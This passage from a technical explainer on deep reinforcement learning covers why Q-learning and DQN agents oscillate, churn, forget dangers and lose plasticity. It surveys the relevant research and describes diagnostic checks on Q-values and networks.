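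Daniela de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2000 that the difficulty extends beyond SARSA to approximate value iteration, which repeatedly computes bootstrapped targets and fits an approximator to them. This procedure may have no fixed point, meaning no set of weights that the next round would leave unchanged, and without one it cannot converge. According to a more recent paper by Meyn, *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*, linear Q-learning does have a fixed point if the training data come from a form of epsilon-greedy policy with a small enough ε, but this does not guarantee that training will reach it.

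Dimitri Bertsekas studied the problem through *policy iteration*, which alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and switching to the policy that looks best under those estimates. The process converges when the values are exact, but Bertsekas argued in a 2011 survey that approximate versions are prone to oscillation, chattering and convergence to poor policies. His 2018 survey, *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts them with *aggregation*, which replaces the original problem with a smaller one built from groups of similar states. Because the smaller problem is itself an ordinary decision problem, policy iteration on it converges as usual.

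Convergence also improves the guarantee on the final policy. Bertsekas gives worst-case error bounds that are tighter by a factor of 1 − γ when the policies converge, which makes them a hundred times smaller at γ = 0.99. The typical difference may be far smaller. An aggregation method can still produce a poor policy if its groups are too coarse, though Bertsekas points out that the cause is then easy to identify and that adding groups will help.

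In experiments published in 2020, Young and Sutton tested a range of methods that combine approximate values with greedy choices. They observed oscillation, multiple fixed points and, in some cases, consistent convergence to the worst policy. This last result is hard to reconcile with the hope that chattering stays close to a good policy.

### One problem, three endings

*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) supplies much of the missing theory. Gopalan and Thoppe later extended it to include replay and a target network in *Does DQN Learn?* (*IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, 2026).

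Their main example has two states, two actions and two weights. Each state-action pair has two features, the first of which is the pair's true optimal Q-value, so the weights (1, 0) represent all four values perfectly. The agent trains much as a DQN does, with epsilon-greedy exploration, a replay buffer and a target network, but it estimates Q-values with a linear function of the features instead of a neural network.

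Gopalan and Thoppe ran the same problem three times with the same settings and starting weights, so the runs differed only in their random draws. At those starting weights, the greedy policy was already the best one. One run converged to the best policy, another converged to a worse policy, and the third ended up switching between two policies, both worse than the one it had started with.

The transition probabilities, rewards and features that Gopalan and Thoppe print for the problem are enough to work out what happens in each greedy region. Averaged over the data that policy *a* gathers, the pull is

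$$f(\theta) = b_a - A_a\theta$$

The vector *b* depends on the rewards in the data, and the matrix *A* depends on the features and transitions. The pull is zero at one point, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the region's *landmark*, and this point may lie outside the region. In the table, "2, 1" means the policy that takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2.

| Greedy policy | True value from state 1 | True value from state 2 | Landmark | Region that contains the landmark |
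|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2.58 | 1.91 | (1, 0) | Its own |
| 2, 2 | 0.39 | −0.55 | (0.23, −0.59) | Its own |
| 1, 1 | −1.34 | −1.52 | (−0.61, −0.14) | That of 1, 2 |
| 1, 2 | −2.38 | −2.76 | (−1.18, 0.69) | That of 1, 1 |

An agent can keep either of the first two policies indefinitely, because the data gathered under each pull the weights towards a point inside that policy's own region. Under policies (1, 1) and (1, 2), the data pull the weights towards a point in the other policy's region, so the agent keeps switching between the two. These are also the two worst policies of the four.

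The agent stays with these poor policies because of the data they produce. Only one of the four state-action pairs, action 2 in state 1, has a positive reward (0.785). Both policies take action 1 in state 1, so the rewarding pair makes up only 1.0 to 1.4 per cent of their data. If the agent stored each pair's value separately in a table, that would be enough to correct the estimate eventually. Here the same two weights also have to fit the rest of the data, and the estimate for the rewarding pair stays at about −2.9, while its true optimal value is 2.58.

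None of this would show up as divergence. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −0.785 and 0.785, every return must lie between −7.85 and 7.85. The estimates at the point where the agent chatters all lie between −2.9 and −1.7, so a check for soft divergence would not detect a problem. A plot of the average Q-value would eventually flatten.

### Sliding along a border

A differential equation is the usual tool for analysing where such an algorithm ends up. When the step sizes are small, the noise averages out and the weights follow the pull. This works as long as the pull changes smoothly with the weights. At the border between two greedy regions the pull jumps, and the equation can fail to predict what the algorithm does. In the example with one weight, the pull at 0 is +1, so according to the equation 0 cannot be a resting point, although the algorithm converges there.

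Gopalan and Thoppe therefore use a *differential inclusion*, which allows a set of directions at each point instead of just one:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \in h(\theta)$$

Inside a region, *h* contains only that region's pull. On a border, it contains the pulls from both sides and every weighted average of them. In the example with one weight, *h*(0) is the interval from −1 to +1. This interval includes a pull of 0, so the weight can stay at 0.

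With two weights, a border is a line. If the pulls on both sides point towards it, the weights cannot leave it. Their movements across the line cancel out, leaving only movement along it, which control theorists call a *sliding mode*. The weights stop where the two pulls point in exactly opposite directions.

In the two-state problem, policies 1, 1 and 1, 2 meet at such a point, at weights of roughly (−1.07, 0.20), where the two actions in state 2 have the same estimated value, about −1.70. The pull on the weights is about 8.5 times as strong under policy 1, 1 as under policy 1, 2. For the two pulls to cancel, the agent has to spend about 8.5 times as long on policy 1, 2, weighting each update by its step size. It therefore follows that policy, the worst of the four, for nearly 90 per cent of its training from then on.

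The answer to Sutton's question about the quality of the chattering solution is therefore discouraging, at least for Q-learning on this problem. The solution need not even be a local optimum in the ordinary sense. The regions on either side of the border also adjoin the regions of the two better policies, but the updates never move the agent into them.

The inclusion also helps to explain why the three runs ended differently. Without noise, weights that start in the region of the best policy either stay there or cross into the region of policy 2, 2, where they either settle or cross back. They cannot reach the chattering point, so a run that starts with the best policy and ends by oscillating must have got there through random error. The step size in these experiments was 2/n at update n, so the first few updates were very large, and an unlucky early batch could move the weights into a distant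 region. Smaller early steps would probably have kept more of the runs near the best policy, making the bad endings less likely from this starting point without eliminating them.

### What the theorem covers

Gopalan and Thoppe's main theorem is that, in linear Q-learning and linear SARSA with epsilon-greedy exploration, the weights either grow without bound or converge to a set in which every point has at least one noise-free path that stays in the set forever. Such paths, joined by arbitrarily small jumps, also lead from any point in the set to any other. The set can be a single point, such as a landmark or a point on a border, or in principle a loop around which the weights keep moving.

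The theorem needs several conditions:

- Every epsilon-greedy policy must keep visiting all the states, in proportions that settle down over time.
- The step sizes must shrink in the way that tabular Q-learning requires.
- The target network must follow the main weights on a faster schedule, so that the gap between the two vanishes.
- No feature may be a combination of the others.
- Replay must be idealised. Instead of storing transitions, the algorithm draws states from the long-run distribution of a recent policy.

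The theorem does not apply to DQN on Atari, which uses a nonlinear neural network and a learning rate that does not shrink in the required way. Gopalan and Thoppe argue that trouble in such a simple setting casts doubt on more complicated ones, which is a reasonable warning but an extrapolation. Even for the two-state problem, they identify four possible end points (the two landmarks, the chattering point and an unstable point that any disturbance would drive the weights away from) but do not formally prove that there are no others.

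The theorem's differential inclusion does not depend on the length of the replay buffer, the refresh rate of the target network or the schedule of step sizes. Adjusting these settings, which is the usual remedy, may change which end point a run reaches, but it cannot remove any of the possible end points. In Achiam and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, a smaller step can prevent some kinds of divergence.

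Convergence does not guarantee a good policy either. In a second problem with two states and two actions, Gopalan and Thoppe find that linear DQN always converges to the worst of the four policies. From state 1, that policy has a true value of −4.36, compared with −0.34 for the best. The features in this problem cannot represent the true values, so it is weaker evidence about flexible approximators than the first example. But runs from different seeds would all reach the same policy, and an evaluator could easily mistake that agreement for a sign of success.

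### Whether large networks escape

A large network can represent the true Q-values of a small test world very closely, but it may still not learn them. In the first two-state problem, the linear function could represent the values perfectly, yet two of the three runs missed them. Whether training finds suitable weights, even when they exist, depends on how an update for one state-action pair changes the estimates for the others, which the matrix K measures in Achiam and colleagues' analysis.

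Tabular Q-learning has greedy regions too, and its pull also jumps at their borders, but Gopalan and Thoppe prove that it still converges. Without noise, the pull in every region shrinks the largest error in the table, at a rate that depends on 1 − γ and on how often the agent visits its rarest state-action pair. This guarantee does not hold when estimates share weights. A large network lies between these two cases and may oscillate less if it can adjust its estimates almost separately, but its size alone does not determine whether it will.

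Evidence from full-size agents is harder to interpret. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update changes the greedy action in about a tenth of all states in a typical DQN run on Atari. Gopalan and Thoppe cite this work, along with Young and Sutton's, as experimental evidence of problems such as policy oscillation. But control experiments by Schaul and colleagues suggest a different cause. The rapid changes continued when they fixed the distribution of the training data, and dropped dramatically when they replaced the deep network with a linear function.

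If chattering between greedy regions explained the rapid changes, fixing the data should have removed their cause. In Q-learning, the average pull jumps at the border between regions only because the agent starts gathering different data. The targets do not jump, because they use the highest Q-value and the competing actions are tied at the border. Since the rapid changes persisted with fixed data, shifts in the agent's own data cannot be their main cause. The second result is also evidence against chattering as the explanation, because the theory of chattering applies most directly to linear functions.

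Deep networks may still oscillate. Schaul and colleagues measured how much the policy changes from one update to the next, whereas oscillation depends on whether it keeps returning to the same few alternatives. A network could do both, changing its actions rapidly in many individual states while slowly alternating between two overall strategies. Holding the data fixed is not a safe cure for oscillation, because learning becomes more off-policy as the policy changes, which brings back the risk of divergence.

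### When one observation covers two situations

Oscillation is easier to produce when the agent cannot observe the full state of its environment, which is called *partial observability*. Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right. A press earns a reward of 1 if it differs from the previous press and 0 if it repeats it. The agent cannot observe which button it pressed last, so every step looks the same to it and it has only two Q-values to learn, one for each button.

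If "left" has the higher Q-value and ε is 0.1, the agent presses left 95 per cent of the time, so most presses of either button follow a left press. Pressing left then earns an average reward of 0.05, while pressing right earns 0.95. Both buttons lead to the same observation, so the discounted future value in the target is the same for both and does not affect the comparison. Training lowers the estimate for "left" relative to "right" until "right" is higher. The agent then presses right 95 per cent of the time, the average rewards reverse, and training pushes the estimates back the other way.

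Here each greedy region sends the agent into the other. This happens because a single observation covers two situations in which the same button has different values, and the agent's policy determines how often each occurs. The estimates are correct averages for the data the agent has just gathered, but they become wrong once it acts on them.

When a Q-learning agent has limited observations, different situations can produce the same input. A larger network would not help, because identical inputs always produce identical outputs. The agent learns an average value across those situations, and that average shifts whenever its behaviour changes. State aggregation also treats different situations as one, but it solves a smaller problem that stays fixed while the policy changes.

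A smoother policy would stop the switching during training. A *softmax* policy chooses actions with probabilities that rise gradually with their Q-values, so a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the data. Several earlier convergence analyses rely on such policies. In the two-button world, a softmax agent could settle at equal Q-values and press each button half the time, earning 0.5 per press on average. But an evaluator who then tested the greedy policy would see the agent press one button repeatedly and earn nothing after the first press.

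Showing the agent its previous press solves the problem. The agent can then distinguish two states, and a Q-table would converge to the policy of alternating between the buttons, which earns 1 per press. DQN's stack of four Atari frames helps in a similar way, since one frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. However, four frames cover only a fraction of a second, so an agent without any other memory can still confuse situations that differ because of earlier events.

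## Interference: how learning in one state changes behaviour in others

*Interference* is the effect of a training update for one state on the Q-value estimates for other states. It occurs because all of a network's Q-values depend on the same weights. It often helps by letting DQN apply what it learns on one Atari screen to similar ones. It does harm when the network represents two states similarly but they need different estimates.

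In the four-cell world, the most rewarding route goes right from A and then down from the flower bed, F. Suppose Q(A, right) is 47.5 and Q(A, down) is 46.5, both roughly correct, but Q(F, down) is 46 when it should be 49. An update on the move from F to the goal raises Q(F, down) by 2. If the network treats the two cells as similar, Q(A, down) might rise by 60 per cent of that, to 47.7. That is now the highest value in A, so the agent will go down onto the gravel next time, although it has learned nothing new about gravel. In Achiam and colleagues' analysis, the 60 per cent is the entry in the matrix K for the effect of (F, down) on (A, down), divided by the entry for the effect of (F, down) on itself.

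Interference can change an agent's greedy actions within a single update. Over thousands or millions of updates, it can erase what the agent learned about a danger. Over a whole run, a network can also lose much of its ability to learn, and interference seems to be part of the reason.

### Policy churn

*Policy churn* is a change of the greedy action in many states after one or a few updates. Schaul and colleagues measured it on 15 Atari games, with three seeds per game, in Double DQN and a very different agent, a variant of R2D2. The R2D2 variant has a memory, a network three times as large as Double DQN's, and 192 copies gathering data in parallel.

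The target network made it easy to measure the effect of a single update. Each refresh makes it a copy of the current network, so after the next update it is exactly one update behind. At those moments, the team compared the two networks' greedy actions on states from the replay buffer. On average, one update changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states for Double DQN and 6 per cent for R2D2.

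Each DQN update has been measured to change the greedy action in about 10 per cent of states. A full Atari run has about ten million updates, so the greedy action in the average state changes about a million times. Specialists expected far less change. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in a tenth of all states, the median answer was 1,000.

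Most of these changes do not improve the policy. On Pong, the agent's preferred action still changed in about 5 per cent of states per update late in training, when its play was arguably optimal. Game scores can stay steady despite this because many choices don't affect the reward. A falling character can't steer, for example, and "up, then left" often leads to the same place as "left, then up". But actions with equal rewards can have different safety scores. In the four-cell world with clipped rewards, churn between the two routes would leave the agent's training reward unchanged while its safety score jumped between 38 and 47.

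#### The action gap

How easily errors change a choice depends on the action gap. Chen and colleagues point out that even unbiased errors can make the greedy choice wrong, which happens when the error in favour of the worse action exceeds the gap. If two actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of √2. For a gap of Δ, the probability of a wrong choice is therefore

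$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table assumes that the agent averages four networks with independent errors, which halves the standard deviation of each estimate.

| Action gap | Wrong choice, one network | Wrong choice, average of four networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 24% |
| 1 | 24% | 8% |
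| 2 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.2% | Less than 0.001% |

The gap in cell A is 1, so 24 per cent of networks with errors of this size would take the less rewarding route. Chen and colleagues average several networks to reduce these mistakes. They tested groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks on four Atari games, and larger groups generally scored higher, though less consistently on Breakout. Networks trained on the same data share some errors, so the real benefit is probably smaller than in the table.

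The table gives the chance of a wrong choice at one moment, not the chance that the next update reverses the choice. The chance of a reversal depends on how far the update moves the two estimates relative to each other. A wide gap between the estimates makes both wrong choices and reversals less likely. Schaul and colleagues tested this with Advantage Learning, a method that artificially lowers the values of inferior actions. It widened the gaps and substantially reduced churn.

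They ruled out shifts in the agent's own data as the cause, along with two other possibilities. Churn stayed about as high when they replaced bootstrapped targets with complete observed returns, and giving the agent redundant actions made little difference. Deeper and wider networks churned more. Their best explanation is that updates are noisy and any update to a deep network can affect every state, so training keeps changing which action has the highest Q-value.

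#### Churn as exploration

Atari games are nearly deterministic, so an agent with a fixed greedy policy would keep seeing much the same situations. A greedy policy that changes all the time gathers more varied data. Schaul and colleagues compared four versions of Double DQN to find out how much this matters:

- The standard agent acted with the current network and made random moves with probability ε = 0.01.
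- Another version set ε to 0 after the first 2 per cent of training. It still performed well in many games.
- A third kept ε at 0.01 but acted with the target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames. Its scores were sometimes lower.
- The last version set ε to 0 and also acted with the target network. Its performance collapsed in most games.

Churn can therefore replace random exploration, but the agent needs much less of it than DQN produces. In a further test, Double DQN chose its actions using a separate copy of the network. Refreshing that copy about every 1,000 updates was enough to keep most of the benefit.

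#### Reducing churn

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, argue that churn builds on itself. In a DQN, the process would run like this:

1. An update changes Q-values for states outside the training batch.
2. In some of those states, a different action now has the highest value.
3. Once the target network has copied these changes, they enter the targets for earlier states.
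4. Training towards those targets changes the weights again, which causes more unintended changes elsewhere.

The feedback is stronger in actor-critic methods, which train one network for values and another for the policy. Updates to the value network change the policy in unintended ways, and changes in the policy alter the value targets.

Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch from the buffer and penalises changes in its Q-values since the previous update:

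$$L_{\text{CHAIN}} = L(\theta_t) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(s,a)\in B}\big(Q(s,a;\theta_t) - Q(s,a;\theta_{t-1})\big)^2$$

L is the ordinary DQN loss, B is the second batch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. CHAIN penalises the changes caused by the last update. Ideally it would penalise those from the coming update, but they are not yet known.

Over six seeds on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari-style games, CHAIN significantly reduced churn in Double DQN and improved learning speed and final scores, most clearly on Asterix and Seaquest. It also helped PPO, whose limit on policy changes covers only the states in its training batch. With networks four times as wide as usual, PPO's average return on a simulated walking ant rose from 3,014 to 4,917. Penalising value churn only slightly improved two actor-critic methods, TD3 and SAC. Tang and Berseth suspect that the target network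 already reduces some of the value churn in these methods.

These gains are consistent with the evidence that churn helps exploration, because CHAIN only reduces churn. Schaul and colleagues saw the worst results when they removed nearly all churn from the agent's behaviour along with its random moves. A moderate reduction looks safe as long as the agent still explores in some way. However, the penalty limits useful generalisation as well as harmful interference.

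Another approach allows Q-values to vary but makes behaviour less sensitive to them. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) uses softmax policies, which spread probability more evenly over actions as their *temperature* rises. Suppose one network values two actions at 1.0 and 0.9, and another values them at 0.9 and 1.0. Their greedy policies choose different actions, but at a temperature of 1 their softmax policies choose the first action 52 and 48 per cent of the time, respectively. The general result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the two sets of Q-values differ by at most d in a state and both policies use a temperature of at least d/κ, the divergence between the policies is at most 2κ.

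An agent in training has no access to the Q-values of other runs, so Hussing and colleagues estimate d from the disagreement between two value networks in the same run. On 18 continuous-control tasks, their method reduced the divergence between policies from different runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance of returns by about half, but it slowed learning somewhat. The agent would lose this protection in a test that switches it to greedy actions.

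### Forgetting danger

Value estimates for states the agent no longer visits are especially vulnerable to interference, because no new data corrects them. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a PPO agent in a small maze called Four Rooms. Its value network overestimated the value of areas it had rarely visited, and early policy updates made the agent avoid them. The agent therefore never gathered the data that would have corrected the estimates, and after about 80 rounds of training it forgot much of what it had learned. The proposed remedy is to freeze the policy while a separate exploratory policy gathers data, until the value estimates stop changing much.

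Good behaviour can itself cut off the supply of data. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied agents that learn to avoid a catastrophe and then return to it. The cycle has five stages:

1. The agent meets the catastrophe several times. These transitions enter the replay buffer, and training lowers the Q-values of the actions that led there.
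2. The agent now avoids the catastrophe, so it stops collecting examples of it.
3. New transitions overwrite the old examples in the buffer.
4. Updates for safe states keep changing the shared weights, and the estimates for dangerous states drift.
5. A dangerous action eventually has the highest Q-value again. The agent takes it, meets the catastrophe and starts over.

A larger penalty for the catastrophe doesn't break the cycle, because the examples that carry the penalty also leave the buffer. Keeping every transition only slows the cycle. Suppose an agent falls off a cliff 1,000 times in its first million steps and never again. After 100 million steps, one stored transition in 100,000 is a fall, and a random batch of 32 includes one about every 3,100 updates. Tabular Q-learning avoids this problem because a table entry stays the same until the agent tries that action in that state again.

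Random exploration can keep giving the agent experience of a danger that is one move away. In the four-cell world, an agent with ε = 0.1 that prefers the gravel still steps onto the flowers in 2.5 per cent of its moves from A. The risk of forgetting is greater when a catastrophe takes several wrong moves in a row.

#### A hill with an edge

Lipton and colleagues built a simple world, Adventure Seeker, to produce this failure. The agent stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and starts each episode between 0.25 and 0.75. Each action moves it 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward on each turn equals the agent's position, so it increases as the agent climbs to the right. If the agent moves past either edge, it falls off and the episode ends.

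The best policy is to move right below some threshold and left above it. An agent that hovers around 0.9 earns about 0.9 per turn for as long as it plays. One that starts at 0.5 and always moves right earns about 37 in total before it falls. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 90 for hovering and about 1 for stepping off the edge, so the network has to learn a very steep drop within a few hundredths of the hill. Everywhere else on the hill, the network learns from the data that being further right is better.

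DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, and it kept dying periodically. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DQN settled into a constant failure rate, although a perfect policy would never drop the pole. An evaluator who tested a checkpoint between relapses would see an agent that appeared safe.

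#### A separate memory for danger

The remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the program stores the states that preceded it in a danger buffer, which it never overwrites. Earlier states from the same episode go into a safe buffer. The fear network trains on batches drawn half from each, so examples of danger stay common in its training data even when the agent no longer meets any. Its prediction, F, then lowers the Q-learning target:

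$$\text{target} = \text{usual target} - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, with λ = 40 and a warning range of five steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 attempts. On Cart-Pole, some runs with a short warning range survived for millions of steps, but others failed repeatedly because the fear network detected danger only five moves before a fall, when it was too late to recover. The team therefore used a range of 20 steps.

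Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised the reward in all three. It reduced the number of lost lives on Asteroids but not on Seaquest, where the agent may have learned to lose lives when doing so earned more points. The largest gain was on Freeway, where the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed. That agent had no good policy to forget, so this gain is evidence that the penalty speeds up learning, not that it prevents forgetting.

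Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophic states more often, but this did not improve on ordinary DQN. If the only problem were missing examples of catastrophes, it should have helped. They conclude that the agent also needs warnings about the states that lead to a catastrophe. This fits the Cart-Pole result, but they give no figures for the replay test, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly they tried it.

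#### The cost of fear

The penalty changes the task, so the best policy under it may earn less of the original reward. Lipton and colleagues bound this loss for rewards between 0 and 1. If the original best policy is in a danger state with probability at most p, its average penalty is at most λp per step. The best policy for the penalised task must score at least as well on that task as the original best policy does, and removing the penalties cannot lower its score. Its average reward per step on the original task is therefore at most λp below the optimum.

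With λ = 0.5 and p = 1 per cent, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40 and the same p, it could reach 0.4, and once p exceeds 2.5 per cent the bound is larger than the greatest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing. This may well happen in Adventure Seeker, because the positions with the highest rewards are right beside the edge. The bound also assumes that the fear network is accurate and that the agent finds the best policy, which DQN often fails to do. A second theorem allows for errors in the fear network and shows that their effect shrinks as the network gets more data.

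Lipton and colleagues' method also requires someone to label the catastrophes, though only after they happen. This is easy when the catastrophe is a lost life in a game. In a safety test with a hidden safety score, however, the labels would give the agent some of the information that the test withholds.

### Loss of plasticity

*Plasticity* is a network's ability to change its predictions in response to new data. A DQN needs it throughout training, even on a single game, because its targets and data change as its policy improves. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count plasticity loss among the factors that make deep reinforcement learning unstable and sensitive to random seeds.

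The problem also occurs in supervised learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrates it on a sequence of thousands of image-classification tasks, where there is no policy or bootstrapping to confound the result.

#### Early data and heavy reuse

In 2022 Nikishin and colleagues described *primacy bias*, in which an agent overfits its earliest experience and then struggles to learn from later data. According to Chen and colleagues, the effect is worst at a high *replay ratio*, when the program makes many updates for each step of play. Programmers choose high ratios so that the agent needs less data, but the network then trains repeatedly on the little data the agent has collected.

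Nikishin and colleagues addressed this by resetting some of the network's weights at intervals. The resets leave the replay buffer intact, so the agent can relearn from its stored data. They have worked well, especially when data are scarce, but they can discard useful knowledge along with the bias. They also complicate testing, since a checkpoint saved shortly after a reset may perform badly even if training is going well.

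Chen and colleagues connect heavy reuse to an imbalance among the weights. They divide the largest weight in a layer by the layer's 99th percentile, ignoring signs. If 99 per cent of the weights are no larger than 0.1 and the largest is 2, this *spike ratio* is 20. In their agents, the spike ratio rose during training, and it rose more at replay ratios of 2 and 4 than at 1, mostly in the layers after the image-processing part of the network. Their algorithm resets only layers whose spike ratio passes a threshold, which should preserve more of what the network has learned than resetting on a fixed schedule. The measurements do not establish that spikes cause the loss of plasticity.

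#### Neurons that stop responding

Sokar and colleagues reported in 2023 that many neurons in these networks become *dormant*, meaning they output values close to zero for nearly all inputs. A rectified linear unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes its input below zero for every state in the data, both its output and its gradient are zero, so further training on those states cannot reactivate it by changing its own weights. Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, finds dormant neurons and gives them new random weights.

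*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same kind of collapse in DQN and Rainbow when the environment changed over time. Only a tiny fraction of units remained active. Replacing the units with CReLUs, which pass on both the positive and negative parts of a signal, reduced the loss of plasticity. But the agents still failed to reuse their past experience effectively, because new learning kept overwriting what they had learned before.

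#### Gradients that fade with depth

*Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how the training signal, the gradient, travels backwards through a network from the output. Each layer multiplies the gradient by a factor. If ten layers each halve it, less than a thousandth reaches the earliest layer.

The team first trained image classifiers and shuffled the labels at intervals, so the networks had to keep relearning. Shallow and deep networks both learned well when the labels stayed fixed. When the labels were shuffled, shallow networks partly recovered after each change, while deep ones collapsed and their gradients shrank. This suggests that depth becomes harmful when the targets keep changing, as they do in Q-learning.

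They found the same pattern in PQN, a recent Q-learning method that uses neither a replay buffer nor a target network. As they added layers, returns and gradients collapsed, more neurons became dormant, and the network's internal representations of different states became less varied. They reported similar behaviour in DQN and Rainbow.

Two changes kept the gradients larger. One connects the output of the image-processing layers directly to every later layer, which gives the gradient a short path back. The other replaces the usual optimiser with one that accounts for the curvature of the loss. An agent with both changes beat ordinary PQN on 90 per cent of 57 Atari games, with a median relative improvement of 83 per cent over three seeds. Both changes affect more than the size of the gradients, so the scores are stronger evidence that the changes improve performance than that larger gradients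 are the reason.

#### The link back to churn

Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* that interference and the loss of the ability to learn can develop together. As an agent moves through a sequence of tasks, its gradients for different inputs become more alike. If the gradients for two state-action pairs are identical, any small update changes both value estimates by the same amount. Interference between the pairs is then at its maximum, and the agent cannot learn the difference between them.

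The rows of the matrix K become nearly proportional to one another, and K loses rank. Tang and colleagues extended CHAIN to sequences of tasks, where the penalty on churn also discourages gradients from aligning. CHAIN improved performance across 24 sets of continual-learning tasks and beat related methods in most. Aligned gradients and vanishing gradients are different conditions, so a remedy for one may not fix the other. Tang and colleagues describe the true causes of plasticity loss as largely unknown.

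Remedies that work with one training method also often fail with another. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a range of them on agents that learn only from their current policy's data. Several methods that had worked elsewhere failed, and some did worse than no remedy. The methods that worked consistently, from gridworlds to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, were what Juliani and Ash call regenerative, meaning that they keep pulling the network back towards a freshly initialised state. A newer paper, *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning*, instead proposes building a fixed pathway into each layer beside the trainable one, so that part of the signal cannot drift. Because this changes the architecture and not the training procedure, programmers can combine it with resets or a penalty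 on churn.

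## Measurements that tell the failures apart

An agent's return can fall because its Q-values diverge, its greedy policy oscillates, it forgets a danger, its network stops learning, or the code contains an error. To find the cause, an evaluator has to examine the Q-values, the greedy actions and the network, then change one part of the training program to see whether the problem goes away.

### Why loss and return are not enough

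In supervised learning with fixed labels, a falling loss usually means that predictions are improving. DQN's targets change whenever the program refreshes the target network, so a rising loss can be a good sign. Suppose the target network in the four-cell world still values every action in the flower bed at 0. The target for going right from A is then −1. Once the network predicts −1, the loss on this move is 0, although the true value is 47.51. At the next refresh, the best value in the flower bed rises to 24.5 and the target to 23.26. The squared error jumps to about 588 because the goal reward has begun to affect the target for A.

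A low loss can also hide large errors. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied this for the values of a fixed policy, which are simpler to learn than those of a changing one. The *Bellman error*, ε, is the difference between an estimate and its average target. If Δ is the difference between an estimate and the true value, then

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

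If every estimate is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the targets are 99 too high and the Bellman error is 1. Estimates that are wrong by 1 in random directions have the same Bellman error on average. At this discount factor, an average Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

Missing data weaken the connection further. Suppose every reward is 0 and the data contain only a move from one state to another. Estimates of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second give a Bellman error of exactly 0 on that move, but both true values are 0. Fujimoto and colleagues also trained value functions on a million transitions from the policy under evaluation. Directly minimising the Bellman error gave the lowest error but less accurate values than an iterative method that, like DQN, holds its targets fixed for a time.

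The return curve measures results directly, but many causes can produce the same result. It also usually averages recent training episodes, which include random actions and come from many versions of the policy.

### Comparing Q-values with returns

The check that takes the least computation compares the largest absolute Q-value with the largest possible return. The program does this at regular intervals on a batch of states. In their Atari runs, van Hasselt and colleagues recorded the largest absolute Q-value every 50,000 to 100,000 frames. The evaluator must calculate the largest possible return from the rewards the agent trains on, after any clipping, and should use a tighter limit than r/(1 − γ) where the environment allows one, such as 49 in the four-cell world.

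This check misses inflated values that stay below the limit. Chen and colleagues describe one such case, a loop that occurs after rewarded transitions. The check can also flag an agent that plays well despite inflated values.

To detect inflation below the limit, the evaluator compares predictions with the returns the agent actually collects:

1. Load a checkpoint, switch learning off and let the agent play greedily.
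2. Record the Q-value of each action it takes.
3. At the end of the episode, compute the discounted return from each of those moments, using the training rewards and the training discount factor.
4. Subtract the returns from the predictions and examine the spread of the differences as well as their average.

A time limit can make a correct prediction look too high, because the measured return leaves out rewards after the cut-off. At γ = 0.99, rewards 100 steps ahead have 37 per cent of their undiscounted weight, while those 500 steps ahead have less than 1 per cent. The evaluator should therefore exclude predictions made shortly before a cut-off.

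Accurate predictions do not prove that the policy is good. An agent that has never tried the flowers may value the gravel route at 46.51 and earn exactly that. The comparison also covers only the states the greedy policy visits, so it cannot detect a wrong estimate for a danger the agent currently avoids.

### Checking the network

To find dormant units, the evaluator runs a large batch of states through the network, averages each hidden unit's absolute output, and divides it by the average for the whole layer so that layers can be compared. A unit counts as dormant if the result is below a small threshold, such as 0.01. The measured share of dormant units depends on the batch, since a unit that responds only to a rare danger will look dormant if the batch contains no examples of it. A network can also lose plasticity while all its units remain active, such as when its gradients for different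 inputs become too similar.

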